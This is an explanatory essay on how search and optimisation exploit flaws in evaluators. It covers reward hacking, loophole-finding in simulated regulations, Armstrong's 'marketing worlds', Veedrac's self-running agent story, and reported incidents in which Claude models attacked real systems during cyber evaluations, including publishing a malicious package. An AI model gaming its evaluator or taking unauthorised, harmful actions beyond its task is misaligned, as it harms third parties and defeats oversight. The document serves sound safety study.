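Other results support the objection that some candidates stay out of reach. In a simulated 32-step cyberattack, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of five models, stopped improving before it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think it lacked the ability to go further. When models got no feedback on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of runs were stopped because the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. Some of these models might have found something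 new if the runs had continued.

Starting over can help a model that repeats itself. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten separate runs, the chance of at least one correct answer on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, probably because each problem needs a long run.

Newer models solved harder tasks than older ones, even when both had large budgets. In Hex, extra search could replace training at a predictable rate, but these results give no such rate for language models. All the models were among the strongest of their time, so the study is only indirect evidence about weak ones.

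### Are the evaluator's errors within reach?

An exploit can be much simpler than a real solution. The repair system Kali, for example, passed the tests for 27 bugs just by removing functionality. So a model too weak to do a task may still be able to fake it. In the Vesper experiment, however, the stronger language model produced many exploits, while the weaker one produced none that the reviewer noticed.

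These evaluators scored only computer programs. A weak model would be more worrying if it could also find gaps in laws and contracts.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems to test this. They based 32 on real rules, removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. In one, a traveller earns points by reaching a destination cheaply. A known trick is to buy a ticket to somewhere further on, with a connection at the real destination, and leave the airport there. Another 20 were made-up institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved the same loopholes to fictional worlds.

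The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote strategies, and another model, Gemini-3-flash, served as the simulator. The simulator turned each strategy into a list of actions, worked out their effects from fixed rules and calculated a score. The prompt asked for a high score and didn't mention loopholes.

Liu and colleagues compared four methods, each with 60 strategies per rule system. Independent sampling used the original prompt every time. Repeated prompting added a new rule to the prompt whenever a strategy exploited a loophole. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, had the language model combine two high-scoring strategies and alter the result. Reinforcement learning added new rules as repeated prompting did, and also changed the model's weights after every six strategies to make high-scoring ones more likely. The table shows the average share of known loopholes that each method found.

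| Method | Real rules | Made-up institutions | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Search without any training found more than half the loopholes in the real rules, but evolution did no better there than independent sampling. Reinforcement learning found more, and 91% of its strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 79% for evolution. It had no such advantage on the planted loopholes, and in the fictional worlds both evolution and independent sampling found more than reinforcement learning did.

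In a separate rating by a language model, evolution's strategies scored 1.9 out of 4 for feasibility under the real rules, compared with 2.8 for reinforcement learning's. Liu and colleagues think that evolution's strategies contained made-up details about the institutions. If so, evolution was partly exploiting the simulator, which gave high scores to plans that no real institution would have allowed.

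After the same training, even a small model with 4 billion parameters found 51.9% of the loopholes in the real rules. This is the most direct evidence about weak models, although it comes from training rather than from search alone.

The real loopholes may have been in the models' training data, since news reports and policy documents had described them. The fictional worlds make recall less likely, but people had checked that the loopholes planted there could be discovered. The scoring may also have been generous. A language model judged whether a strategy matched a known loophole, and it agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 pairs. But in the airline system, it counted one paragraph of travel advice, such as carrying only hand luggage and comparing fuel surcharges, as exploiting nine of the ten known loopholes.

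Liu and colleagues also tried to rule out that the strategies exploited the simulator instead of the rules. They showed the strategy-writing model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right only 53.7% of the time, so they concluded that the strategies did not depend on the simulator's biases. This is weak evidence, because a search can select strategies that exploit the simulator even if the model writing them can't predict their scores. Ofria's digital organisms got past a test without any ability to predict its results. When Liu's simulator read a strategy and recorded an action, human reviewers rejected its reading about 14% of the time, so it did have errors that a strategy could exploit.

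The study therefore shows that search can find gaps in rules written in ordinary language, including some that resemble gaps people have used. It doesn't show that the strategies would work against a real airline or tax office, because none was tried outside the simulation.

### Does a larger budget reach the errors?

The earlier evidence on whether a larger search leads to more exploitation was mixed. A longer search found the Q\*bert bug and the cache policy that kept everything, and larger samples lowered the accuracy of best-of-N with a flawed reward model. But Feldt's programs exploited the brake simulator almost at once, and a larger search is safe when a proof assistant checks the result. Liu and colleagues gave every method the same 60 strategies, so their comparison doesn't test the effect of a larger budget. When they extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the rule systems,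 the model kept finding new loopholes, although the highest scores mostly came early.

In 2014, Stuart Armstrong made a theoretical argument that a large search could be dangerous even without a malicious AI. He first imagined a malicious AI that designs possible futures for people to inspect. It could design what he called a siren world, which seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering. But a siren world is a possible future whether or not an AI designs it, so a search through all possible futures would also find it.

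He thought "marketing worlds" were a further danger. These are futures that score extremely well because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. A truly good future would probably score lower, since its inhabitants would put less effort into displaying their happiness. More careful inspection doesn't solve the problem, because the search then selects futures that impress the more careful inspector.

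Armstrong's remedy was to search less thoroughly. Suppose one future in a million is good, and one in a trillion is a trap that scores higher than any good future. A search of 1,000 random futures will almost certainly find neither. A search of ten million will almost certainly find a good one and has only a 0.001% chance of finding a trap. A search of ten trillion will almost certainly return a trap.

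Armstrong came to prefer taking the first acceptable future instead. In this example, that rule returns a trap about once in a million searches, whatever the budget. It works only if traps are rarer than good candidates. GenProg followed the same rule, and most of the patches it returned were wrong.

Armstrong's argument is about a search through every possible future, but a weak model can propose only the plans it can write. Its weakness therefore limits the search, much as a small budget does. This could prevent the search from finding traps, but it may also prevent it from finding good plans.

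### Does a system have to maximise its score?

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that the problem comes from a particular kind of design and that other designs may avoid it. They described two children whose mother wants them to work hard. The first cares only about how she would rate his plans. As he gets cleverer, he looks for anything that raises the rating, including flaws in her judgement. The second cares about working hard, and although he also weighs up plans, he has no reason to look for one that would fool his mother.

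Anyone who chooses between options is subject to the optimizer's curse. A researcher in a bad mood may underrate the best of three projects, but the mistake will probably be small. The curse becomes dangerous when a system searches an enormous number of plans for the highest-rated one, because some of those plans will exploit flaws in the evaluator.

Critics replied that the child who cares about working hard still has to judge which plans involve hard work, and that his judgement can be wrong. Turner answers that this child wants to avoid such mistakes, whereas the other child benefits from them. Another objection is that systems that maximise may beat those that don't. Turner thinks maximising is wasteful, because a maximising system has to protect its evaluator from its own search.

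Turner and Baker were writing about what an AI system tries to achieve, so their alternative doesn't remove the danger from an outer search. Best-of-N returns whichever of a language model's answers scores highest, even if the model isn't trying to score well. Evolution selected among creatures in the same way, although they had no goals.

### What changes when the search acts through tools?

In most of the older cases, the search tried its candidates inside a simulator, and people looked at the winner before they built or used anything. Sims's falling towers, for example, could not hurt anyone because they were simulated. A few candidates did have side effects. One GenProg variant deleted the files that held the correct answers, and some evolved jailbreaks crashed a server.

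*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes selection, which means looking through candidates for those that score well, from control, which means steering towards a goal as events unfold, as a heat-seeking missile does. The paper gives examples instead of a formal definition, and some systems do both. Evolution and best-of-N are selection. A language model that runs commands on a live computer is closer to control, because each command changes the situation and may be impossible to undo.

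When a search tries its candidates on live systems, the trials themselves can do harm. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting someone's data, a search of 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of doing so at least once, and a larger search has a higher chance. Even a perfect evaluator wouldn't prevent this, because it rejects a harmful attempt only after the attempt has run.

Veedrac (2022) tells a story about how text can turn into action in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. A user asks a language model for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model has no goals or memory, and each answer reflects only about ten seconds' worth of human thought. It replies with a short program that prompts the same model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

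In the main version of the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it, but in another version the user runs it. The program might crash or order a dozen batches of paperclips. It might also start many copies of itself, some of which detect that they are badly coordinated and write code to fix this. The result would be a powerful system that repeatedly calls a model no smarter than before. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from very good answers to broad questions. A model may propose an agent without wanting anything, because an agent is an effective way to carry out such answers.

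Veedrac's story depends on a strong model, one with better intuition than any human has ever had. One critic found the essay more like a story than an argument, and objected that carrying out a plan requires thinking along the way. Veedrac replied that the model does produce its actions step by step. Another reader pointed out that many highly optimised results are harmless, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood. Veedrac agreed about that example but thought it was safe only because the task leaves so little room for different solutions.

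The user's decision not to run the program is an important safeguard that many current systems lack. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, models ran their own commands on most of the tasks, though inside isolated environments. If the isolation fails, a command could reach a real system without anyone having to approve it.

### When the simulation was real

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which this happened. Anthropic develops the Claude models and tests their hacking skills before release. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access. Four models broke into real systems in seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

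In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the incidents. Anthropic then thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later reran the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes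 the incidents to biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no sign of goals beyond the task.

The incidents support only the premise about harm outside the simulator. The models were strong, each run involved a single copy of a model, and Anthropic didn't vary a search budget. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but this kind of harm can also occur without a mistake in the setup. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), another Anthropic report, mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

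The reruns also suggest how selection could make matters worse. In one incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. Suppose a developer starts 100 such runs and keeps the one that retrieves the hidden information. A run that stops because the target is real can't retrieve it, so the search would favour runs that continue the attack. By the time one was selected, most of the 100 might already have attacked the target.
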